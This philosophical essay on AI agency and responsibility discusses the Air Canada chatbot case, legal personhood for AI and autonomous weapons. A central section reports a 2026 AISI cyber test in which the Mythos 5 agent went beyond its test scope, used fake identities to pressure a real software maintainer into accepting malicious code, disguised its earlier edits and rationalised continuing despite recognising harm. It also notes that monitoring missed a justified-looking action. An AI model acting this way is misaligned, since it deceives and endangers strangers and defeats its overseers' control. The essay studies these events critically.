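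This gives the warning about agency washing only partial support. A description of a machine can apparently make its user look less responsible, even if it adds nothing about what the user did. But the developers did not benefit in the same way, at least when people knew the developers had been careless. None of the experiments compared calling a system an "agent" with calling the same system a "tool", which would be a more direct test. And people who blame a machine may still want a company to pay. Carro and Lagnado mention the families of two American teenagers who killed themselves after becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. The families blamed the chatbots but sued the companies that made them.

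### Can an attribution be mistaken?

If agency is only a status that people grant, it is hard to see how anyone could grant it wrongly. Timaite and Castelle are not entirely consistent about this. They write that language models *are* agents for the researchers who test them for deception and scheming, because these researchers already treat the models as having obligations and being able to anticipate others' reactions. But they also compare the researchers to the witch-doctors of the Azande, who used divination to find hidden culprits, and this comparison makes sense only if the researchers are getting something wrong.

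The relational view does allow for one kind of mistake, claiming a standing that one has no authority to grant. Air Canada, for example, could not make its chatbot a separate legal entity by arguing that it was one.

People can also be mistaken about what someone with a certain standing is able to do. If a league appoints a referee who doesn't know the offside rule, the appointment is valid and her whistle stops the game, but a player who assumes she knows the rule is wrong. Similarly, a legislature could make chatbots legally responsible for their statements, but Air Canada's chatbot still wouldn't have C$812.02, and the threat of losing that sum wouldn't make it more accurate.

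Facts of this kind also matter when people decide whether to grant a standing. Timaite and Castelle point out that California has granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate. A regulator who revokes a permit needs a reason, and the most obvious reasons concern how the cars drive. The relational view explains what having a permit means, but not which cars should get one.

Fossa, in *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension*, also denies that usage settles such questions. He cites Alan Turing's remark that if the common use of words decided whether machines can think, we could find the answer with a Gallup poll, an idea Turing thought absurd. Fossa accepts that nobody can control how language changes, but he thinks we can still choose words better or worse and give reasons for our choices.

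He observes that we describe new machines with words for living things, such as "autonomous", because the machines take over functions that only living things used to perform. He thinks we can't avoid this, because inverted commas look awkward and invented technical terms are too cumbersome to catch on. He advises treating such words as analogies. Someone who calls a machine autonomous should work out in what respect it resembles an autonomous person and then look for the differences, which the shared word tends to hide.

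Air Canada's chatbot resembled an autonomous employee in that it answered customers without anyone typing the replies. But an autonomous employee might also notice that her instructions contradict the airline's published policy and ask her manager which is right. We cannot assume that a chatbot will do this just because we call it autonomous too. Fossa adds that using the word for machines can change what it means for people. If "autonomous" comes to mean only "able to work unsupervised", people may start to judge one another by that narrower standard.

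Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, opposes the relational view more directly. He distinguishes three kinds of agency. A system has artificial agency if its behaviour appears goal-directed, and delegated agency if people have also authorised and constrained it for some purpose. Moral agency requires accountability and intentional action based on an understanding of norms. On this account, Air Canada remained responsible for what its chatbot told customers, even though it had delegated the job of answering them.

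That seems right for Air Canada. But Radanliev's broader claim, that responsibility always remains with people, relies partly on comparisons with old stories such as that of the Golem, a clay protector whose human makers could override it. These stories show that people have long worried about delegating power to artificial beings, but they can't establish that every future system will lack an understanding of norms.

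### Legal agency without moral agency

Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates moral from legal agency. He also asks whether the agent is an individual or a collective, and whether it is human. This gives eight combinations:

| Combination | Example | Fourie's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult who does wrong | Conventional |
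| Individual, legal, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Collective, legal, non-human | A corporation that sues a supplier | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A nation that bears guilt for a war | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
| Collective, moral, non-human | A corporation that has moral duties of its own | Contested |
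| Individual, legal, non-human | An animal or AI system whose acts create legal duties | Controversial |
| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system that does wrong | Controversial |

Fourie also distinguishes legal agency from legal personhood. A legal person can have rights and duties, while a legal agent can create, change or end them by acting. A newborn who inherits a house is a legal person and owns it, but someone else has to sign the papers to sell it.

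A legal status for AI would not imply moral agency, because legislators can have other reasons for granting one. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, distinguish ontological reasons, which concern what an entity is like, from functional ones, which concern what good the status would do. Corporations have legal personhood largely for functional reasons. Personhood lets a company own property and take on debts separately from its shareholders, and it doesn't require proof that the company has a conscience. Moral agency doesn't guarantee full legal agency either. A fifteen-year-old can deserve blame for treating a friend badly, but in most places she cannot sell a house on her own.

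Bertolini and Episcopo find nothing in current machines that would require the law to treat them as persons, but they think a narrow legal personality might be useful for certain applications. The European Parliament once urged the European Commission to consider an "electronic personality" for robots, but the idea did not gain momentum, and a proposal by the Parliament in October 2020 seemed to exclude it.

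Fourie wants to reopen the question for AI systems whose harmful behaviour nobody can adequately attribute to a particular human decision. He would have the system's legal agency supplement, not replace, the responsibility of its developers, owners and deployers. This answers the worry about agency washing, as long as courts apply it that way. In the Air Canada case, it would have let Moffatt sue the chatbot as well as the airline.

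It is less clear what Moffatt would have gained. A corporation can pay damages because it has assets, and its directors can change what it does next. A law could require owners to set money aside for their AI systems, but requiring them to buy insurance would also compensate victims, without creating a new legal person. Fourie acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how such systems could bear duties or what should happen when they breach them. Until somebody does, the case for giving them legal agency is weak.

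### Agents and tools

Lawyers also use "agent" for someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. Bertolini and Episcopo explain that an agent's agreements bind the principal if the agent acts within her authority, or if the other party could believe in good faith that she did. Only the principal needs full legal capacity. They think a machine could play a similar role without being a legal person, for instance by concluding a contract for the person who set it to work. This is close to what Johnson and Noorman call surrogate agency.

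In this sense, calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped Air Canada. Moffatt also spoke by phone to an employee, who quoted about $380 for each flight. Suppose she had carelessly added that customers could claim the discount after travelling. Under vicarious liability, an employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work, even if it chose and trained her carefully. The employee may be liable too.

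A tool cannot be liable, so the claimant usually has to show that its owner was careless, although many legal systems make an exception for defective products. The Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the chatbot roughly as a tool when it asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The airline might have won if it had tested the chatbot thoroughly and the false answer had been a freak event, but it could not have used the same defence for a negligent employee.

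For companies, then, "tool" can be a safer label than "agent". They would escape responsibility only if a chatbot counted as an independent person who was not acting for them, and it is hard to see how one that answers customers on an airline's own website could.

To apply the rule for employees to chatbots, a court would have to decide what counts as negligence by a chatbot. It could compare the chatbot's answer with what a competent employee would have told the customer. Timaite and Castelle cite recent legal scholarship that describes AI agents as "inherently insolvent" and considers vicarious liability still relevant to them.

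## An AI agent that deceived a software maintainer: what moral agency requires

Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, but the tribunal did not need to ask whether the chatbot had lied. In July 2026, an AI agent made up several people to get harmful code past a programmer, and in that case it is harder to avoid asking whether the agent lied.

The agent was in a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that measures what AI models can do. AISI ran the same exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. Each agent had to complete a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents access to the real internet so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do.

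In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's approval. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the 17 actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol's 2 actions occurred in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3%).

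In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project unrelated to the test. It then used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

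Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or instructed it not to. AISI had not thought it necessary to prohibit deception, because the models' developers had trained them to behave acceptably. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt implied that the task could not be solved within its limits. But agents also exceeded those limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Some orchids look so much like female bees that they deceive males into trying to mate with them, but nobody calls the orchids dishonest. If Mythos 5 can be dishonest, it did something wrong, and otherwise it only put people at risk.

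### Four kinds of ethical agent

In 2006, the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical-impact agent has good or bad effects, whatever anyone intended. Moor's example was the robots that replaced enslaved boys as camel jockeys in Qatar. An implicit ethical agent has safe or honest behaviour built into it, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to work out what to do, as a chess program works out its moves. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements. Moor's model was an ordinary adult, who has consciousness, intentions and free will.

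Mythos 5 had an ethical impact because a real person had to deal with its messages and code. Anthropic had trained it to behave well, so it was also meant to be an implicit ethical agent, but the training failed in this case.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 was an explicit ethical agent. Like many recent models, it writes out a chain of reasoning before it acts, and this reasoning sometimes mentioned ethical concerns. In one replay of the incident, it wrote that it should be careful because a real user was active in a public discussion, and then that the situation was "presumably staged". So it could represent an ethical consideration, but Moor's definition also requires that the consideration help determine what the machine does. An engineer could check this in a program with explicit ethical rules by reading the code, but checking it in a language model requires changing the considerations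 and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes too.

### Good and evil without minds

Floridi and Sanders would count Mythos 5 as a moral agent without asking whether it has a mind. In their "mindless morality", an action is morally significant if it can cause good or evil, and an agent is a moral agent if it can perform such actions. Some artificial agents can, so they count as moral agents.

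Mythos 5 plausibly meets their three criteria for being an agent, at least if an observer records a whole run. It responded to the maintainer's project, kept working without new instructions, and changed its approach when earlier attempts failed. Getting malicious code into software that people use could cause evil.

Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable if it is the source of good or evil, and responsible if it also deserves praise or blame, which does require intentions and understanding. In their example, a search-and-rescue dog that finds somebody buried in snow is the source of a good action, but it thinks it is playing a game and deserves no moral credit. An artificial agent that is accountable for evil can be modified, disconnected or deleted. AISI did something like this when it stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within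 an hour of the alert.

A critic can say that this takes away most of what made moral agency matter. Johnson denies that machines can be moral agents because they cannot freely intend what they do. Mindless morality does not contradict her, because the term "moral agent" has a less demanding meaning there. Floridi and Sanders can reply that when every human involved in a harm acted reasonably, people who look only for someone to blame may overlook its source. That is a good reason to monitor AI agents and set standards for their behaviour, but it is not obviously a reason to call them moral agents, since AISI was able to stop the runs without doing so.

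Under mindless morality, the verdict on Mythos 5 is also the same whatever it took the maintainer to be. Suppose two agents send identical messages, one with good evidence that the recipient is a character in the exercise and the other with good evidence that the recipient is a stranger. Floridi and Sanders can say that this difference affects responsibility, but their account of moral agency leaves it out, even though most people would want to know about it before calling either agent dishonest. The omission also makes the account easy to apply, since applying it requires only a record of what the agent did.

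### Whether a moral agent has to be conscious

In 2009, Kenneth Himma argued for a much more demanding view:

1. A moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules.
2. Nothing can do these things unless it is conscious, meaning that it has experiences of its own.
3. So nothing can be a moral agent unless it is conscious.

Himma does not conclude that artificial moral agents are impossible. He thinks it depends on whether a machine could be conscious.

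Mythos 5's reasoning in the original run included text that looks very much like deliberation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which it weighed whether its surroundings were real and concluded that GitHub, the public site that hosted the project, was probably real. On Himma's view, this was deliberation only if Mythos 5 was conscious. More such text could not show that it was conscious, because the model learned to write from text by conscious people. Comparing the model's internal workings with theories of consciousness might provide better evidence, but those theories disagree about what consciousness requires.

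The second premise is the questionable one. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a robot that can be given any capacity except consciousness, and asks whether it could be a moral agent. She considers four capacities that moral agency seems to require: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She argues that none of them needs phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience. But she thinks a moral agent does need access consciousness, meaning that information in one part of its mind is available to others, such as memory and reasoning.

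Her case about action relies on ordinary mental states. Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Some philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler answers that if getting what we want causes pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the wanting. She only has to show that some beliefs, desires and intentions lack feeling, not that all of them do.

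However, Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people. John Searle held that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. If he was right, we can't conclude anything about a robot from these examples. Semler can point out that the most popular theories define belief by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal role, and that none of these definitions includes feeling. Anyone who agrees with Searle has to reject all of these theories, which is a reason to doubt his view but doesn't prove it wrong.

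Carissa Véliz, who supervised Semler's doctoral thesis, had defended the opposite conclusion in 2021. Her argument is about sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a sentient being can value things.
4. Algorithms are not sentient.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

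Véliz compares algorithms to the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which are just like people except that they have no experiences. She argues that an algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number for how much each one counts. She also thinks nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without knowing what pain feels like.

In the AISI case, Mythos 5 pressured a stranger under false names and tried to expose other people to malicious code. If this was wrong, it was wrong in a different way from inflicting pain. Perhaps something that had never felt anything could still understand that lies make people act on false information and that people object to this. Semler thinks that abstract moral concepts such as equality do not depend on experience, and the concept of deception may not either. Véliz could answer that knowing people object to something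 is different from understanding why their objections matter.

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still learn that it is wrong to injure others. This suggests that Véliz asks for too much when she requires experience of pain itself. But her third premise requires only that a moral agent feel something, and these people are not a counterexample to it, because they know from fear and disappointment what it is like for things to go badly.

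If Véliz is right, the most relevant evidence about a language model would be evidence of sentience, which is as hard to get as evidence of consciousness. Moral concepts are easier to test for. Semler suggests that having them involves telling moral norms from conventional ones. Most children learn early that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. Researchers could ask a model about similar cases. Right answers would not be enough for Semler, who doubts that just using moral words correctly amounts to having the concepts.

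### When Mythos 5 had reason to stop

There is better evidence about responsiveness to moral reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose account of responsibility made the idea popular, divided it into recognising reasons and reacting to them. We can test for both by giving a system a reason to stop and seeing what it says and does. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did roughly this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, although they were studying the causes of the incident rather than moral agency.

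During a long task, the software running an agent periodically replaces the record of the agent's work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the malicious change, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. In each trial, they then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

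With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and go beyond the test. With all 16, it still continued in all 25 trials. Either preparing an attack or carrying one out counted as continuing. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 trials. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

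Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the reason to stop when someone asked, but it didn't act on it while working. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap in five other models. When the question was instead whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5 and two of the others.

This doesn't prove that Mythos 5 was unable to respond to moral reasons. A smoker may say sincerely that smoking will harm her children and then light another cigarette in front of them, and we still consider her a moral agent. Mythos 5 also stopped in 22 of the 25 trials with the explicit instruction. Fischer and Ravizza think that if someone would react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, she can react to others. Alfred Mele objected with the example of a man so afraid of going outdoors that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. That hardly shows that he could go out for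 a lesser reason. Mythos 5 may be similar, since an order usually stopped it but the prospect of harming a stranger did not, and an agent can follow an order without responding to any moral reason.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, which weakens the defence that it made an honest mistake. That defence would liken the model to someone who fires at what she takes for a mannequin, and so has not tried to kill anyone. One of the bad reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which the model took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid justification in the models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which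 the conclusion depends partly on what would let the model finish its task.

When a person persuades herself of something because it suits her, the resulting mistake is usually a poor excuse. A hunter who wants to shoot, and so tells himself that a rustle must be a deer, is to blame if he shoots a hiker. If Mythos 5 were a moral agent, its bad reasoning would count against it in the same way. The researchers suspect that its training favoured conclusions that helped it complete tasks, but they call their evidence indirect because they did not have the details of the training.

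They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios in which the models could attack an outsider to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The models with "GPT" in their names come from OpenAI, and the rest from Anthropic.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted the final step | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
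| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 scored the same, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it thought the attack was impractical. Someone who doesn't rob a bank because the vault looks too strong isn't showing respect for property. A test of moral agency therefore has to cover why a model held back as well as whether it did.

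The table can't show whether any model held back for a moral reason, because it puts "out of scope" and "harmful" in one category. The scope was a rule of the exercise that the examiners could have changed, but changing it would not have made it acceptable to harm a stranger. A better test of moral restraint would permit the attack, make it easy, and leave the harm as the only reason not to go ahead.

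The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing whether they would behave well, which may be why they held back. All of these findings about reasons rely on what the models wrote, which may not be what produced their behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's score is especially hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

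In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) calls something a deontic moral agent if its actions can be morally wrong, and a responsible moral agent if it can also be held responsible for them. Something that was only a deontic moral agent could do wrong, rather than just cause harm, without deserving blame. If Mythos 5 were such an agent, it would have wronged the maintainer, but there would be no point in resenting it for that.

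Semler thinks that existing AI systems are neither kind of agent. She argues that they cannot act intentionally because they have no mental states, and that they lack both moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. She submitted the thesis in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic released Mythos 5, so she could not have considered this case. The replays give her view some support, because if a model answers as though the maintainer is real but acts as though the maintainer isn't, it is hard to say which it believes. Her view would be harder to defend if a model acted on its own answers even when nobody seemed to be watching. On the present evidence, Mythos 5 probably did not do wrong in the way a person would have.

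### Asking how to treat such systems

Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe proposed in 2020 that philosophers stop arguing about whether machines meet the conditions for moral agency. They think the debate has stalled between supporters of a standard conception, which requires a mind like ours, and supporters of a functionalist one, which is based on what a system does. They also find the debate conceptually confused and of little practical use. They would instead ask how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume the participants are moral agents.

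Reviewing code in a public software project is such a practice. Maintainers ask contributors to explain their changes and give weight to other people's opinions of them. This works because most contributors are honest and have a reputation to lose. The false identities took advantage of this trust. A project could respond by accepting code from AI agents but ignoring their reviews, or by requiring a named person to vouch for everything an agent submits. It could adopt either rule without a theory of consciousness.

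Behdadi and Munthe can accept the objection that we can't decide how to treat something without knowing what it is like, because the facts we need may be narrower than the ones philosophers argue about. Maintainers need to know, for instance, whether telling an agent that it is about to harm a real person would stop it. In the replays, this information did not stop Mythos 5, and a direct order did not always stop it either. So it would be unwise to rely on reasoning with such an agent, or on orders alone, whether or not it is a moral agent.

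The proposal works less well for blame. Suppose blaming AI agents calmed the victims and did no damage. It would be useful, but it would still be a mistake if the agents did not deserve it, and to know whether they do, we need an account of who deserves blame. Semler also thinks that moral agency matters to how we use machines. She argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to current AI systems, even if their outputs are accurate, because this replaces what should be a moral action with mere behaviour. Behdadi and Munthe may be right that the old debate has done little to help anyone decide such questions, but we may still need it for some of them.

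### Human control over a moral agent

Marcus Arvan has asked what would happen to human control if people built artificial moral agents. We might hope that such agents would need less control. If Mythos 5 had understood why deceiving a stranger is wrong, and had cared, it might have stopped by itself, and AISI would not have had to rely on an alert maintainer.

Arvan is doubtful, and considers three ways of building such an agent. If it followed moral rules without understanding them as we do, he expects it would behave inhumanely. If it understood morality somewhat as we do but lacked some of our faults, he fears that correcting those faults would magnify others. For example, a machine incapable of favouritism might be too ready to sacrifice one person for a small benefit to many. If it had a moral psychology like ours, it would probably share our failings. His argument about the third seems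 the most convincing, because human beings are moral agents and still need oversight from auditors and police.

A moral agent could also be harder to control. It acts on its own judgement, so it may refuse an order. Refusal would be welcome if a user wanted help with a weapon, but not if somebody was trying to stop an agent that had misjudged the situation. A moral agent might also be harder to monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitoring would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. An agent that was better at moral argument could presumably produce more convincing justifications, whether or not they were sound.

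Arvan also worries that it might be wrong to control agents with a moral psychology like ours. They would plausibly be conscious and have interests and wills of their own, so they should have rights and freedoms similar to ours. People would then face what he calls the New Control Problem of making sure that humans and these agents have a morally appropriate amount of control over *each other*. He thinks this would require what David Hume and John Rawls called the circumstances of justice, which include a rough equality of power, and he expects these to be very hard to bring about.

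Even then, stopping an attack would not be wrong. We restrain people who attack others, and AISI could justifiably have ended those runs whatever rights the agents had. Other kinds of control would be harder to defend. Järviniemi and colleagues put each of ten models through 225 replays of a made-up situation to see what the model would do, and developers routinely retrain models whose behaviour they dislike. Few people would accept either being done to a human without consent.

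How far this worry extends depends on the dispute about consciousness. If Semler is right, there could be a moral agent that has no experiences and so could never feel pain. She argues that such agents would differ from human ones in morally important ways, and that their lack of consciousness would exclude them from some roles in the moral community. Perhaps retraining such an agent would wrong nobody. But a Kantian, who holds that the capacity to govern oneself by reasons deserves respect in its own right, might still think that we should try to persuade the agent before we rewrite its values.

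## Autonomous weapons: who answers for what a machine does

In March 2021, a panel of experts reporting to the UN Security Council published its findings on the civil war in Libya. The panel described an offensive that forces loyal to the UN-backed government had begun a year earlier against Khalifa Haftar's troops. As those troops retreated, the panel wrote, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted them down and attacked them. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed so that they could attack without a data link to an operator. Some newspapers concluded that machines might have hunted people on their own for the first time.

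The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. The panel did not clearly claim that it had steered itself. The word "or" leaves open which weapons attacked whom, and the remark about the data link describes only what the weapons could do. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* reports that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source.

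The manufacturer, STM, denies it. According to the EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive said that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the drone strikes. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes a similar denial from İsmail Demir, who then ran Turkey's defence procurement agency. Both men had an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't easily check their claims. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article from The Verge in which the analyst Zachary Kallenborn says that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether it is used autonomously or manually.

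In the 1980s, Israel developed the Harpy, a weapon that picks its own targets. It circles an area for up to nine hours and drops onto any air-defence radar it detects. Like a thermostat, it reacts to one kind of signal. The International Committee of the Red Cross explained in a 2021 statement that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, or the precise time or place of the attack. The weapon strikes whatever matches a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. A child walking down the street doesn't give off radar signals, as Kallenborn says, but software that recognises soldiers by sight might mistake her for a soldier.

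Suppose a Kargu-2 in Libya did select its own targets and misidentified a family's car as an army vehicle. We would want to know who should answer for the deaths.

### The case for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that nobody may be responsible for what some machines do. He assumes that a person is responsible for something only if she had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. With ordinary machines, we can tell who had control from the operating manual. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

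A learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn by trial and error how to reduce waiting times. One day they leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had adapted to the building's traffic. Nor could it have removed all such faults in advance, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible. He also thinks society can't do without learning machines, so it has to find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

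Matthias concludes too quickly that people who can't predict what a machine will do have no control over it. A firm that stores fireworks under a block of flats can't predict when they will go off, but it is responsible if they do. The lift manufacturer likewise knew that its lifts would sometimes make mistakes, and it could have added a rule that nobody waits more than five minutes. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without warning buyers of the dangers. He dismisses statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee how any particular lift will behave, but people are often responsible for taking a risk even when they knew only its size.

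It is also unclear how much of the argument applies to the Kargu-2. STM advertises that the drone has machine-learning software on board, but that doesn't show that the drone keeps learning after it is sold. If it doesn't, an army can test the exact version it will use. Matthias's other worry would remain, because nobody can inspect a neural network and read off what it has learned. Testers could show the drone ten thousand pictures of cars and still miss the one it would mistake for an army vehicle.

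Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, doesn't think we have to accept the gap, at least in war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges. Sparrow asks whether we could fairly blame the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine.

The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft would sometimes attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. Sparrow also thinks that the more autonomous a system is, the less responsible its programmers are for its choices, just as parents aren't responsible for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out, but she did not order this attack, and if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, she could not control which ones it chose.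 Sparrow thinks blaming the machine makes no sense because we could not punish it. To be punished, it would have to be able to suffer, and a machine that could suffer would be very different from the ones armies are likely to have.

Sparrow adds a premise from just war theory, that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He concludes that using an autonomous weapon would be unethical because nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.

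*If Robots Kill, Who is to Blame?* introduces this argument through Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes his own decisions in battle, so the adults who sent him don't fully control what he does, but he is too young to be blamed. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons could be in the same position, too independent for their commanders to be responsible for what they do but not capable enough to be responsible themselves.

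Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers seems to count against him. If an officer arms a group of ten-year-olds and sends them into a village, most people would hold him responsible for whatever they do there, and would blame him more because he couldn't predict it. Sparrow could reply that we blame the officer for recklessly using children, which is a different wrong from the massacre. But then his argument covers only cases where the makers tested the weapon properly and the commanders used it with care, and it committed an atrocity anyway.

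Sparrow's problem also arises only for machines that make complicated choices without understanding why some of those choices are wrong. If a machine is as simple as a Harpy, its commander is in a position like that of an officer whose artillery shell lands in the wrong place, which nobody finds philosophically puzzling. A machine that met the same conditions for moral agency as a human soldier could take the blame itself.

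### The decision to deploy

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) rejects an assumption behind the argument for a responsibility gap, that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. The officer who launched the Kargu-2 presumably decided whether to launch it, over which road and at what time of day, even though she did not pick out the family's car. If she knew that refugees were using the road, it hardly matters that the drone selected the car.

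This reply works well for careless commanders but is less convincing for a commander who had good reason to believe that the road was empty and the drone reliable. She still had control in the sense that nobody would have died if she had kept the drone on the ground, but a driver has the same kind of control when a child runs out from behind a parked van and is hit.

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks beyond the commander, because armies already divide responsibility along the chain of command. An autonomous weapon would act within limits set by people at several levels, so its creators and the civilian and military leaders in charge of it could share responsibility for what it did. In the Libyan example, a ministry may have bought the drone after too few tests, and an intelligence officer may have reported without checking that the road was clear.

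Investigators should look for such people, but they may find that none of them deserves much blame. If five people each made a small, forgivable mistake, it is not obvious that their mistakes add up to responsibility for a war crime.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that somebody accept responsibility in advance. A person could take a prestigious office on the condition that she will answer for whatever the machines do, even if she has no other connection to it. Similarly, someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the money if he doesn't pay, although she spent none of it.

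The comparison with a loan supports requiring compensation, and perhaps resignation. It doesn't support punishment, because we let people take on someone else's debt but not serve someone else's prison sentence. Sparrow asks for someone who can *justly* be held responsible for the deaths, and signing a document doesn't make an officer guilty of a massacre. Requiring a signature might still make massacres less likely, because an officer who knew she would lose her post over one would want to see the weapon's test results before signing.

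Simpson and Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call Sparrow's argument the "responsibility trilemma" and reject his focus on responsibility. They think the important question is whether the weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, and that some autonomous weapons could do so. This changes the question, perhaps for the better. Soldiers already cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, for instance when a shell has a fault that no inspection could have found. If a just war required a guilty person for every wrongful death, human armies could not meet that requirement either.

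Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that the burden of killing stays with the humans who decide when and how to use force, but adds that refusing to use AI could also be wrong if using it would reasonably have reduced harm to civilians. An army can't establish whether it would have done so from a manufacturer's marketing material.

### Gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think that the whole debate about responsibility gaps is a mistake. On their definition, there is a responsibility gap if an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but nobody can blame any human being for it. They argue that, where the machine itself can't take the blame, this is incoherent:

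1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.

The argument refutes the definition, but Sparrow doesn't need it. He can coherently say that in some cases no blame is fitting because nobody is guilty, and that this is what is wrong with using autonomous weapons in war.

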